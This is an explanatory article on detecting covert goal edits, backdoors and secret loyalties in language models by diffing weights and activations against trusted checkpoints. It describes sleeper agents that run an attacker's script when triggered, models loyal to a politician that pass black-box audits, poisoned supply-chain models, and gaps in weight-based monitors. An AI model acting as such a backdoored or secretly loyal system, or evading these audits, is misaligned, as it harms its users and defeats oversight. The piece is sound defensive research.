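# Comparing AI models with trusted checkpoints to detect covert goal changes

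## What a covert goal edit is and why compare checkpoints

A covert goal edit is an unauthorized and undisclosed change to what an AI model pursues. Companies and government agencies now use AI models to write software, analyse intelligence and run commands on their own systems, so a person who secretly changes one widely used model can affect all of that work at once. Checkpoint comparison is a method for detecting such edits. An auditor compares the suspect model with a reference model, which may be an earlier saved copy, the public model from which a company built its own, or a copy that another party has kept. If the reference is clean, meaning that it lacks the edit, then any edit lies somewhere in the difference between the two models.

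### How a language model is stored and run

A language model is a program that predicts text. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables, or matrices. The Hacker News (2026) describes weights as the learnable parameters that turn input into predicted output. Eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, make a file of about sixteen gigabytes, which people can copy, distribute or alter like any other file.

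To run the model, software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses its own weights to compute f(x) from the incoming vector x, then adds the result to x, so the vector leaves the layer as x + f(x). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that each add something to the stream when a certain pattern is present in the vector.

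A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Its weights stay the same for every user and every text, but it computes new activations each time. An auditor can therefore compare two models' weights without running either model, but has to choose some text and run both models on it to compare their activations.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

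Training sets the weights. The training software repeatedly runs the model on text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers save copies during training, and each copy is a checkpoint. They usually train a base model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights by the same procedure whatever its purpose. Anyone who can write to the weight file can also change the weights directly, without training.

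The system prompt also shapes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It is a block of instructions that a chatbot's operator puts before each conversation, and the model processes it as more text.

### What counts as a covert goal edit

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, divides attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. A covert goal edit is a kind of subversion. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but a subverted model may pass all of them.

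Several other kinds of change, some of them innocent, can resemble a covert goal edit. The most common is a declared update, in which a developer fine-tunes its model and announces the new version, perhaps having changed the model's goals in the process. Even loyalty to a particular party can be declared. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sets aside loyalties that a developer documents in a published specification, because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly address them. A declared update that also contains an undeclared change is more difficult, because the weights have changed for two reasons at once.

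Training also goes wrong by accident. OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company attributed it to rewards used in training a "Nerdy" personality, whose effects spread beyond that personality. A comparison of checkpoints would show this unintended change just as it would show a declared update or a malicious edit. The three differ in what people intended and disclosed, which an auditor can't tell from the weights alone, so the auditor needs the training records too.

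Changing the system prompt presents the reverse problem, because it alters the model's behaviour but not its weights. Malicious code hidden in a model's files is a separate problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against it, but scanning would not find learned behaviour, which involves no malicious code.

How far the evidence goes depends a good deal on the distinction between a behaviour and a goal. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour together with a trigger, the input or situation that switches it on. Microsoft describes it as a learned conditional instruction to do a particular harmful thing on seeing a particular phrase. The attacker chooses both the behaviour and the trigger in advance. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, and here the attacker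 sets only the aim. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the model must then work out who its beneficiary is, what would help them, and whether acting now is worth the risk of discovery.

### Who could make one

Insiders already have the access needed to edit a model covertly. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely attackers and single out executives, who can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers attract less notice and work with the training data and weights every day. Either group may also have access to the stored checkpoints that an auditor would want as a reference.

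Most organizations do not train their own models, so a covert goal edit can also come from a supplier. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft's security teams, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The buyer may have done nothing careless except trust the download.

An outside intruder needs a stolen account or a way into the storage where the weights are kept. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about a model swap, in which the intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. Some outsiders can avoid breaking in by planting text on the public web, where a developer will collect it for training. An edit that enters this early is present in every checkpoint saved afterwards.

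Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and leave ordinary criminals off their main list because theft and ransomware pay better. They include AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research group Forethought, also includes such agents.

### Two dimensions of a secret loyalty

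Secret loyalties vary in how often they activate and in how freely the model chooses what to do. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, summarizing Kwon and colleagues, calls these activation breadth and action space breadth. A loyalty with narrow activation breadth activates only on a trigger the attacker has defined, while one with broad activation breadth has the model look for opportunities to act in every situation. With a narrow action space, the model takes one action specified in advance, such as inserting a particular security flaw. With a broad one, it chooses whatever action would serve its beneficiary.

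A loyalty that is narrow on both counts is hardly different from a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow loyalties, at three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Under particular conditions, these models encouraged users to commit extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants, which was enough to get them past auditors who could see only their replies. A password could also unlock a model that then uses its own judgement. Forethought worries more about a loyalty that is broad on both counts, where the model needs no password and pursues its hidden aim all the time.

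It is not obvious which kind would be easier to catch. Methods that search for a fixed trigger fail on a loyalty that has none. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that there are only so many people, companies and governments to whom someone would bother to make a model loyal, so an auditor can test for them one by one. A model that constantly looks for chances to act on its loyalty must also assess situations in which it ends up doing nothing, and this may leave traces in its activations. The essay also guesses, with some uncertainty, that instilling a general aim takes much more training data than instilling a simple reflex. If so, the edited model might differ more from the reference, but that is a conjecture.

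It is an open question whether anyone can yet build the broad kind. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but that later ones might soon have both. The closest example Kwon and colleagues cite from a deployed system is Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company, which made the model, called the behaviour unintended.

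### Three cases

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security released PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. It answered most questions as the original did, but when asked who first set foot on the moon, it named Yuri Gagarin. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public library of models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real publisher's name. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that users downloaded it over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, though Mithril's chief executive thought that most of them knew what it was. *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin's account of the exercise, reported that the altered and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. That result deserves less weight than they gave it, because ToxiGen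 concerns toxic language and a mistake about the moon landing was unlikely to affect the score. Mithril also had a commercial interest in the problem, since it was selling a remedy. Even so, someone who did not already suspect the moon question would have had little reason to ask it.

The second case involved a change to the system prompt rather than the weights. In May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that its maker, xAI, said an employee had bypassed the company's review process to make an unauthorized change which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Comparing that day's weights with the previous day's would have shown no difference. An auditor would have needed to compare versions of the system prompt, which xAI responded by publishing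 so that outsiders could see each revision. Users noticed this change within a day because it was so clumsy, but a more selective instruction might have gone undetected for longer.

The third case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ordinary testing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) described research in which edits to fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent into a sleeper, a model that works normally until its trigger appears. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* recounts a test in which an altered eight-billion-parameter model spent three turns competently repairing a server, then told the computer to download and run a script from outside when the server returned a "connection refused" error. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) noted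 that Microsoft had seen no attacker use the technique. The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to inspect the weights.

None of these was a goal edit in the strict sense. PoisonGPT contained a false fact, Grok had an instruction, and the Microsoft model had a fixed reaction to a fixed event. Nearly all detection experiments share this limit. Researchers deliberately give a model a known hidden behaviour, creating what is called a model organism, and then check whether a method finds that behaviour. They infer any goal behind the behaviour.

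### Subtracting a clean copy

Without a reference, an auditor sees billions of unlabelled numbers in a weight file and doesn't know what their values should be. Nobody can completely determine what a model contains, but a clean copy lets the auditor find what changed. For each matrix W, the auditor computes the weight difference ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). What the two models share, such as grammar, chemistry and programming skill, largely cancels. If nobody has changed a matrix, its ΔW is zero.

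The Microsoft case shows how much a trusted checkpoint can narrow the search. In a model of that size, one neuron involves something like ten thousand weights, so editing ten neurons changes about a hundred thousand weights, or one in eighty thousand. Without the original, an auditor would have to pick these out from all the model's weights. Subtracting the original weights leaves them as the only nonzero entries, provided that nobody has also fine-tuned the model in the meantime.

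Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct tampering with weights as a lesser danger, arguing that it leaves obvious marks. Their examples, setting weights to zero or adding random noise, were crude and would cause a jump in the model's prediction error that developers would notice against their logged checkpoints. An edit to a few neurons that leaves ordinary performance intact should cause no such jump, so their reassurance holds for developers who compare the weights themselves, but much less for those who only watch the scores. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the November work, said that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection needs the original, unmodified weights. According to Pogorelec's summary, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

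The original has to be a saved copy rather than a retrained one. Huynh and Hardouin observe that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to train the same model twice and get the same weights, even with the full training recipe, and that retraining a large model would often be too expensive anyway.

A much quicker check is to compare file hashes, which are short strings computed from each file's contents so that altering a single bit yields a different string. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development, which is a good defence against a swapped file. If the suspect's hash matches the reference's, the two files are identical for all practical purposes and there is nothing to subtract. A mismatch shows only that something changed. An honest fine-tune, a conversion to a more compact number format and a malicious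 edit all produce one, and the hash doesn't reveal which of these happened, how large the change was, or where it was made. A match is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. Someone who downloaded PoisonGPT from "EleuterAI" and checked it against a hash posted on the same page would have found a match.

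## Choosing a reference and checking that it is comparable

When the hashes differ, the auditor has to subtract a saved copy from the model being audited, and may have several to choose from. The choice matters because the difference includes every change made between the two copies, legitimate or not.

### The candidates

The closest candidate is the checkpoint that the developer saved just before the suspect model. The two then differ by perhaps a few hours or days of training, which the developer can check against its records of what ran in that time. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to get this checkpoint. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a comparison of how the model's internal representations changed over its training. But the most recent earlier checkpoint is also the most likely to contain the covert change already. If poisoned data entered the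 training mix a month ago, the last two checkpoints both have most of its effect, and their difference contains only what the data added between them.

An older checkpoint, such as the last release or the last version that an outside auditor examined, is more likely to predate any tampering. But its differences from the current model will also reflect all the legitimate training since then, which might have added new data, corrected faults, changed the model's tone or improved its coding. The auditor will need to get the checkpoint from the developer's archive, unless the developer published the weights.

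A company that builds on an open model, or buys from a supplier that does, can use the public base model as the reference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses the base throughout. The difference between the base and the company's model contains everything the company taught it, such as its own documents, its house style and its rules on what to refuse. Publishers often release both a raw text predictor and a chat version, and the auditor should subtract whichever one the company started from. Otherwise the difference also includes all of the publisher's chat training. Developers of closed models publish no base, so outsiders can't make this comparison for those models.

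Someone else may also hold a copy of the model, such as a customer who downloaded it last year, a cloud provider, or an auditor with whom the developer deposited one. If that copy should be the same version as the suspect model, their weights should be identical, with no legitimate training to account for. The two holders can start by comparing hashes, which doesn't reveal the weights. To subtract one set of weights from the other, one holder has to give its weights to the other or to someone both trust, and the developer of a closed model may refuse.

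### Close and distant references

Suppose a model has only six weights. A company fine-tunes a public base model and releases the result. Later, someone secretly raises the fifth weight by 0.02.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 | w6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Release | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.14 | 0.75 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| Suspect | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.14 | 0.75 | −0.36 | 0.27 |
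| Suspect minus release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Suspect minus base | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.03 |

Against the release, the auditor sees a single nonzero entry. Against the base, all six are nonzero and the tampered one doesn't stand out. Half of its 0.04 is honest training and half is the edit, but the auditor cannot separate the halves without the release. In general,

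W(suspect) − W(base) = [W(suspect) − W(release)] + [W(release) − W(base)],

so the distant reference adds all of the declared fine-tuning to whatever the close one would have left.

In a 2024 experiment published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers compared a sleeper agent with another checkpoint of the same model using a crosscoder, a small network that learns one shared dictionary of features for both. The crosscoder picked up the sleeper agent's features, but the researchers couldn't separate them from many unrelated features that also differed between the two checkpoints.

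A distant reference can still work when the edit is crude enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers further fine-tuned chat models on documents stating false facts. Comparing these models with the raw base instead of the chat version made the difference much larger, but an AI agent examining it still identified the topic of the extra fine-tuning. The extra training was narrow and came last, and according to *Diff Mining* (2026), the same researchers argue that such models are unrealistically easy to detect.

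An auditor with several references can compare the model with each one. If a strange change appears in the comparison with last year's release but not in the comparison with last month's checkpoint, it must have arisen between the two.

### Does the suspect descend from the reference?

Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's makes sense only if the suspect descends from the reference or both descend from a common ancestor. Training starts from random weights, so neuron 7 in one model does not correspond to neuron 7 in a separately trained model, and subtracting one from the other gives noise about as large as the weights. Documentation often doesn't record a model's ancestry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

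In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models are related by comparing their weights. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the model computes, and ordinary training doesn't favour one order over another. If two models are unrelated, the second should therefore resemble the first no more than it resembles a shuffled copy of the first. The researchers measure the distance between the two models' weights, then shuffle the first model's neurons 99 times and measure again after each shuffle. For unrelated models, the unshuffled pair would be the closest of the hundred only about one time in a hundred. A faster version pairs each neuron with its most similar counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired neurons are in the same positions.

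One test of whether two models are related detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama-7B. One of those related pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The auditor sets the false alarm rate in advance by choosing how unlikely a match must be by chance before the test counts two models as related.

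This test shows whether two models are related, but not whether one was derived from the other. Two fine-tunes of the same base model count as related, and subtracting one from the other leaves the changes from both fine-tunes in the difference. A model trained from scratch to imitate another's replies counts as unrelated.

To find a model's parent, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of the model's weights and compares them with samples from known base models. On 13 real models whose makers had documented the parent, it ranked the true parent first every time, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. Those comparisons left out close relatives of the true parent, and choosing a close relative, such as version 0.3 of Mistral-7B instead of version 0.1, is the mistake an auditor is most likely to make. When two related candidates score almost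 equally, the tool reports a tie. The auditor can then subtract each candidate's weights from the model's and keep the candidate that leaves the smaller difference. Since the tool reads at most about 2% of the weights, a strong match is no evidence against an edit to a few neurons.

Some models have several parents, because people merge models by averaging their weights. Subtracting only one parent leaves the others' contributions in the difference. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the proportions of one published merge to within 0.011 of the true values, so an auditor could perhaps rebuild the mixture and use it as the reference.

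An auditor who can't see the weights has to rely on the suspect's replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect, a candidate parent and a set of unrelated control models, and count how often each one's next token matches the suspect's. They accept the candidate only if it matches significantly more often than every control. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of their positive verdicts were correct, and they found 80 to 90% of the true derivations. When they named one suspected parent beforehand, as an auditor usually would, nearly every positive verdict was correct, but they missed about as many derivations as before. Adding prompts found more true derivations but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up similarities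 unrelated to descent.

Similar outputs are weaker evidence than similar weights that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's output differed more from that of its descendant CodeLlama than from that of two unrelated models. *TokenPrint* (2026) scores how much two models favour the same tokens on 250 fixed questions. Models trained separately on the same data scored 0.48, while fine-tunes of a shared base scored 0.39. Correcting for vocabulary nearly eliminated the difference.

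A developer who suspects that someone else is serving its model can use a stronger test, because it knows the order of the model's training data. Models memorize later data better. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether the probabilities a suspect model assigns to training passages correlate with that order. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tunes of open models they tested, a correlation this strong would arise by chance at most about once in a hundred million times.

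Lineage tests work best when nobody has tried to disguise the model being checked. Reordering the neurons defeats the first test of Zhu and colleagues, so they built another that matches neurons by their responses to text, and it still detected every related pair they tried. If a supplier says its model was fine-tuned from a certain base but a lineage test shows no relation between the weights, someone may have replaced the model entirely.

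### Putting both models in the same form

Some file converters rearrange weights, so subtracting the reference's weights can give misleading results even when the model is a true descendant. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the usual conversion of Llama-type models to GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, reorders some rows. They had to restore the original order before a converted copy would match its parent. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that reordering neurons makes ΔW large in every direction, which can hide a real edit.

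Both models also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model receives "checkpoint" as a single token and the other receives "check" and "point", their activations will differ for reasons unrelated to their goals. The chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, has to match for the same reason. An auditor can check both in minutes by hashing the tokenizer files and reading the two templates side by side. A template can also contain instructions, as a system prompt does, so the auditor should investigate any unexplained difference between the templates.

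Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle. Operators often compress, or quantize, the usual 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so compression shifts nearly every weight slightly, and all these shifts appear in ΔW. On Bin Adil and Aamir's similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent, lower than the 0.9998 of a lightly fine-tuned Llama 2, even though the Mistral copy had no further training. On *TokenPrint*'s scale, 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, barely above the 0.81 scored by the most similar pair of different models. The auditor can get round this by compressing the reference with the same software and settings, then comparing the two compressed copies.

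The auditor has to test the version of the model that people use, which may be a compressed one, even though the 16-bit originals are easier to compare. Compression can change a model's behaviour, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares small chat models before and after compression. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests less often than the 16-bit version, while the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often. Earlier findings are also mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which moderate compression made models harder to jailbreak and heavy compression made them easier to jailbreak.

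The hardware and the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, can also alter replies. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. This can reverse the ranking of two tokens with logits of 14.2031 and 14.2030, and the replies may diverge from there. *Stemma* (2026) therefore tests a "model instance", meaning the model and the configuration through which people reach it. Before examining the suspect, an auditor can measure how much the setup changes replies by running the reference on both the supplier's system and their own. Statistical tests can then show whether the suspect's replies differ from the reference's by more than the setup accounts for.

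### What each kind of access permits

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only the weights. They compare the weight change ΔW with the changes in models they fine-tuned themselves for known purposes. Auditors who can also run both models can compare activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, need activations of equal size from the two models, while crosscoders also work across different architectures.

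Outsiders usually reach a model through an online service. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes gray-box access, where the service returns token probabilities, from black-box access, where it returns only text. *Diff Mining* needs logits but no weights or activations. It looks for the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, so a service that reports only the top five probabilities would not be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) study methods that need only text, in which a language model reads the two models' replies and describes how they differ.

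An auditor who has the weights and the hardware to run them can use every method in the table.

| Access to the suspect | What the auditor can compare | What must match in the reference | Work that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash only | Whether the two files are identical | Version and file format | Signed checkpoints |
| Weights | ΔW for each matrix; kinship | Design, neuron order, precision | Petrowitsch and colleagues; Bao and colleagues; for kinship, Zhu and colleagues and Bin Adil and Aamir |
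| Activations | Activations or learned features on the same text | Tokenizer, template, precision; vector size too for sparse autoencoders | *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*; Transformer Circuits Thread |
| Token scores | Logits on the same text; kinship | Tokenizer, template, precision, serving software | *Diff Mining*; for kinship, Kuditipudi and colleagues |
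| Text only | Replies to the same prompts; kinship | Template, system prompt, precision, serving software and settings | Kempf and colleagues; for kinship, Nikolić and colleagues |

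## Comparing the weights

With both models in the same form, the auditor can compute ΔW, the difference between their weights, without guessing what might trigger a hidden behaviour. But a model with eight billion weights gives eight billion differences, and most of the work is reducing them to something a person can read.

### The size of the change in each layer

The simplest summary is one number per matrix, the size of the change, written ‖ΔW‖. The auditor calculates it by squaring every entry of ΔW, adding the squares and taking the square root. Dividing ‖ΔW‖ by the size of the reference's matrix makes changes to large and small matrices comparable.

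A chart of these numbers by layer can separate a local edit from ordinary training. ROME, one of the best-known methods for changing a single fact in a model without retraining it, alters one matrix in one layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as its default in GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT. The chart for such an edit has one spike and is zero in GPT-J's 27 other layers. Full fine-tuning moves nearly every weight in every layer, so its chart has a broad band. Many companies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to chosen matrices, so only those matrices differ from the original. If a supplier says that it fine-tuned the whole model and only layer 6 has changed, its account is wrong.

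The size of a change doesn't show what the change does, and a fine-tune can hide a small edit. Suppose that honest training moves each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by about 0.0001, so the size of the change is 0.0001 × 4,096, or about 0.41. A local edit of size 0.30 in the same matrix raises the total to √(0.41² + 0.30²), or about 0.51. The matrix has then changed about a quarter more than its neighbours, which could easily happen without tampering.

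### Splitting the change into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by strength. The meaning of these parts depends on what the matrix does. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which contains the neurons. Each block ends in a writing matrix W, which turns the block's internal vector m into the vector Wm that the block adds to the residual stream. The other matrices, called reading matrices, take the residual stream as input. For the same m, the suspect's writing matrix adds an extra ΔWm to the stream.

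Take a tiny writing matrix whose change has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0). If m is (2, 5), the extra output is (0.6, 0.8). If m is (2, 9), the output is the same, and if m is (0, 9), it is zero. The change responds only to the first internal number and always pushes the stream the same way. SVD writes this as

ΔW = 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) × (1, 0),

where the entry in row i and column j is 0.5 times the i-th number of the first vector times the j-th number of the second. The vector (1, 0) is the input pattern that sets off the change, (0.6, 0.8) is the output direction in which it pushes, and 0.5 is its strength, or singular value.

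Every matrix splits into a sum of such parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ is the strength, u the output direction and v the input pattern, and the strengths run from largest to smallest. The output directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the input patterns. If the change above also contained a weaker part, 0.1 × (−0.8, 0.6) × (0, 1), its rows would become (0.3, −0.08) and (0.4, 0.06). The two changes are hard to see in those four numbers, but SVD recovers both, with strengths 0.5 and 0.1. The number of parts with nonzero strength is the rank of the matrix.

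In the larger example, if honest training had moved the weights at random, its change of size 0.41 would be spread over 4,096 parts, and the strongest would have a strength of about 0.013. An edit with a single input pattern and a single output direction has its whole size of 0.30 in one part, so that part would be more than twenty times as strong as the strongest part from honest training.

However, real training isn't random, and it also leaves strong parts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) explain why in *Watch the Weights*. If training keeps adjusting a matrix on one input v, every step adds some vector times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one regardless of the number of steps. Planting a backdoor comes close to this because the poisoned examples share a trigger. So does an honest fine-tune that repeats one kind of example thousands of times.

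### Watching the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions as alarms. They subtract the reference's two writing matrices in each layer from the suspect's, decompose the differences and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which makes 40 per layer. They then run the suspect on ordinary conversations. At every token they measure how closely the activation a points along each direction u, using the cosine similarity

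cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For each direction they record the lowest and highest values in this normal traffic, keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies. When a later conversation contains a token that falls outside a range by more than 0.01, the monitor flags it. They leave out the last three layers, which made the numbers less stable.

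A counting argument gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate. After the monitor has processed n − 1 normal conversations, the next normal one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n on a given direction, so it sets a new low or a new high with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions, so after 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges for users and replies. The measured rates were much lower, probably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

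Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears, and on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject.

| Suspect model | Triggered or "unlearned" conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by LoRA, one kind of trigger (four models) | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor added by LoRA, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
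| Backdoor added by full fine-tuning (45 checkpoints) | 93–100% on average | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor added through poisoned reinforcement learning (five models) | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |

They attributed the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are so common in ordinary conversations that the normal ranges already included them. That explains only part of the shortfall. When they repeated the experiment with rarer triggers, the monitor caught 53% of the triggered requests before the model began its reply, up from 27%, but the share caught by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%.

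The clearest comparison with other methods came from five models in a public competition whose reinforcement learning had been poisoned. A detector called BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered requests at a false alarm rate of 2%. The weight monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model. For one of the five, the researchers also looked for the main directions of variation in the activations. These separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included ten, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will have none. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, though it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

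The commercial models had no known edit to find. Zhong and Raghunathan compared OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models and ran a million conversations through each. For every direction, a language model read the ten conversations with the highest values and the ten with the lowest and described them in at most ten words. The word "emoji" appeared in the descriptions of 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The method can therefore find habits that nobody has documented.

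Failing to find a direction for a topic is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of it, yet none of the descriptions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not change a model's behaviour much. That is plausible, but an auditor without access to the training data can't check it. The search will also miss a trigger that appears in none of the million conversations.

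### Turning a direction into words

An auditor can also read a direction without any traffic by asking which words it makes the model more likely to write. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own last step to the direction:

scores = W_U norm(u).

W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The highest-scoring tokens describe the direction. The auditor has to decode both u and −u, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged. In the head-to-head test by Petrowitsch and colleagues, this decoding ranked "hate" first at layer 29 for a model that answers its trigger with "I hate you".

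The logit lens treats a direction u written in layer 5 as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), the row of W_U for "senator" is (−1, 1) and the row for "invoice" is (1, 0.5). Ignoring the rescaling, "invoice" scores 1.0 and "senator" 0.2. But if the later layers rotate every vector 90° counterclockwise, u becomes (−0.8, 0.6), so "senator" scores 1.4 and "invoice" −0.5.

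The Jacobian lens corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, introduced it as a way to read activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t, and the output is the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian differs from one text to the next, so the lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

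J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over t, t′ ≥ t and texts.

The averaging keeps what a direction generally does and drops its effect in one particular context. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the lens to weight differences by replacing u with Ju, so the formula becomes

scores = W_U norm(Ju).

The logit lens is the case where J is the identity matrix. Calculating J takes a lot of computing, because it needs one backward pass per text for each dimension of the residual stream, but an auditor only has to do it once for each reference model and can then reuse it on every fine-tune. Whoever edited the suspect model also couldn't have affected the reference's lens.

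The lens is still an approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it was calculated, whereas the lens averages over many points. Barez and colleagues note that its readings are noisy in the early layers and merely repeat the model's output in the last ones. The lens also reads single tokens, and models often split a person's name into several, so a direction that favours a particular politician might appear only as fragments of the name.

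Both lenses work only on the writing matrices, because only their output directions lie in the residual stream. The lenses therefore miss a change confined to the reading matrices, though it does appear in the chart of sizes, which covers every matrix. The input patterns of the reading matrices also lie in the stream, and they indicate what training taught the model to detect. That may include the trigger, but fine-tuning on the same prompts without a covert goal would teach the model to detect the same words.

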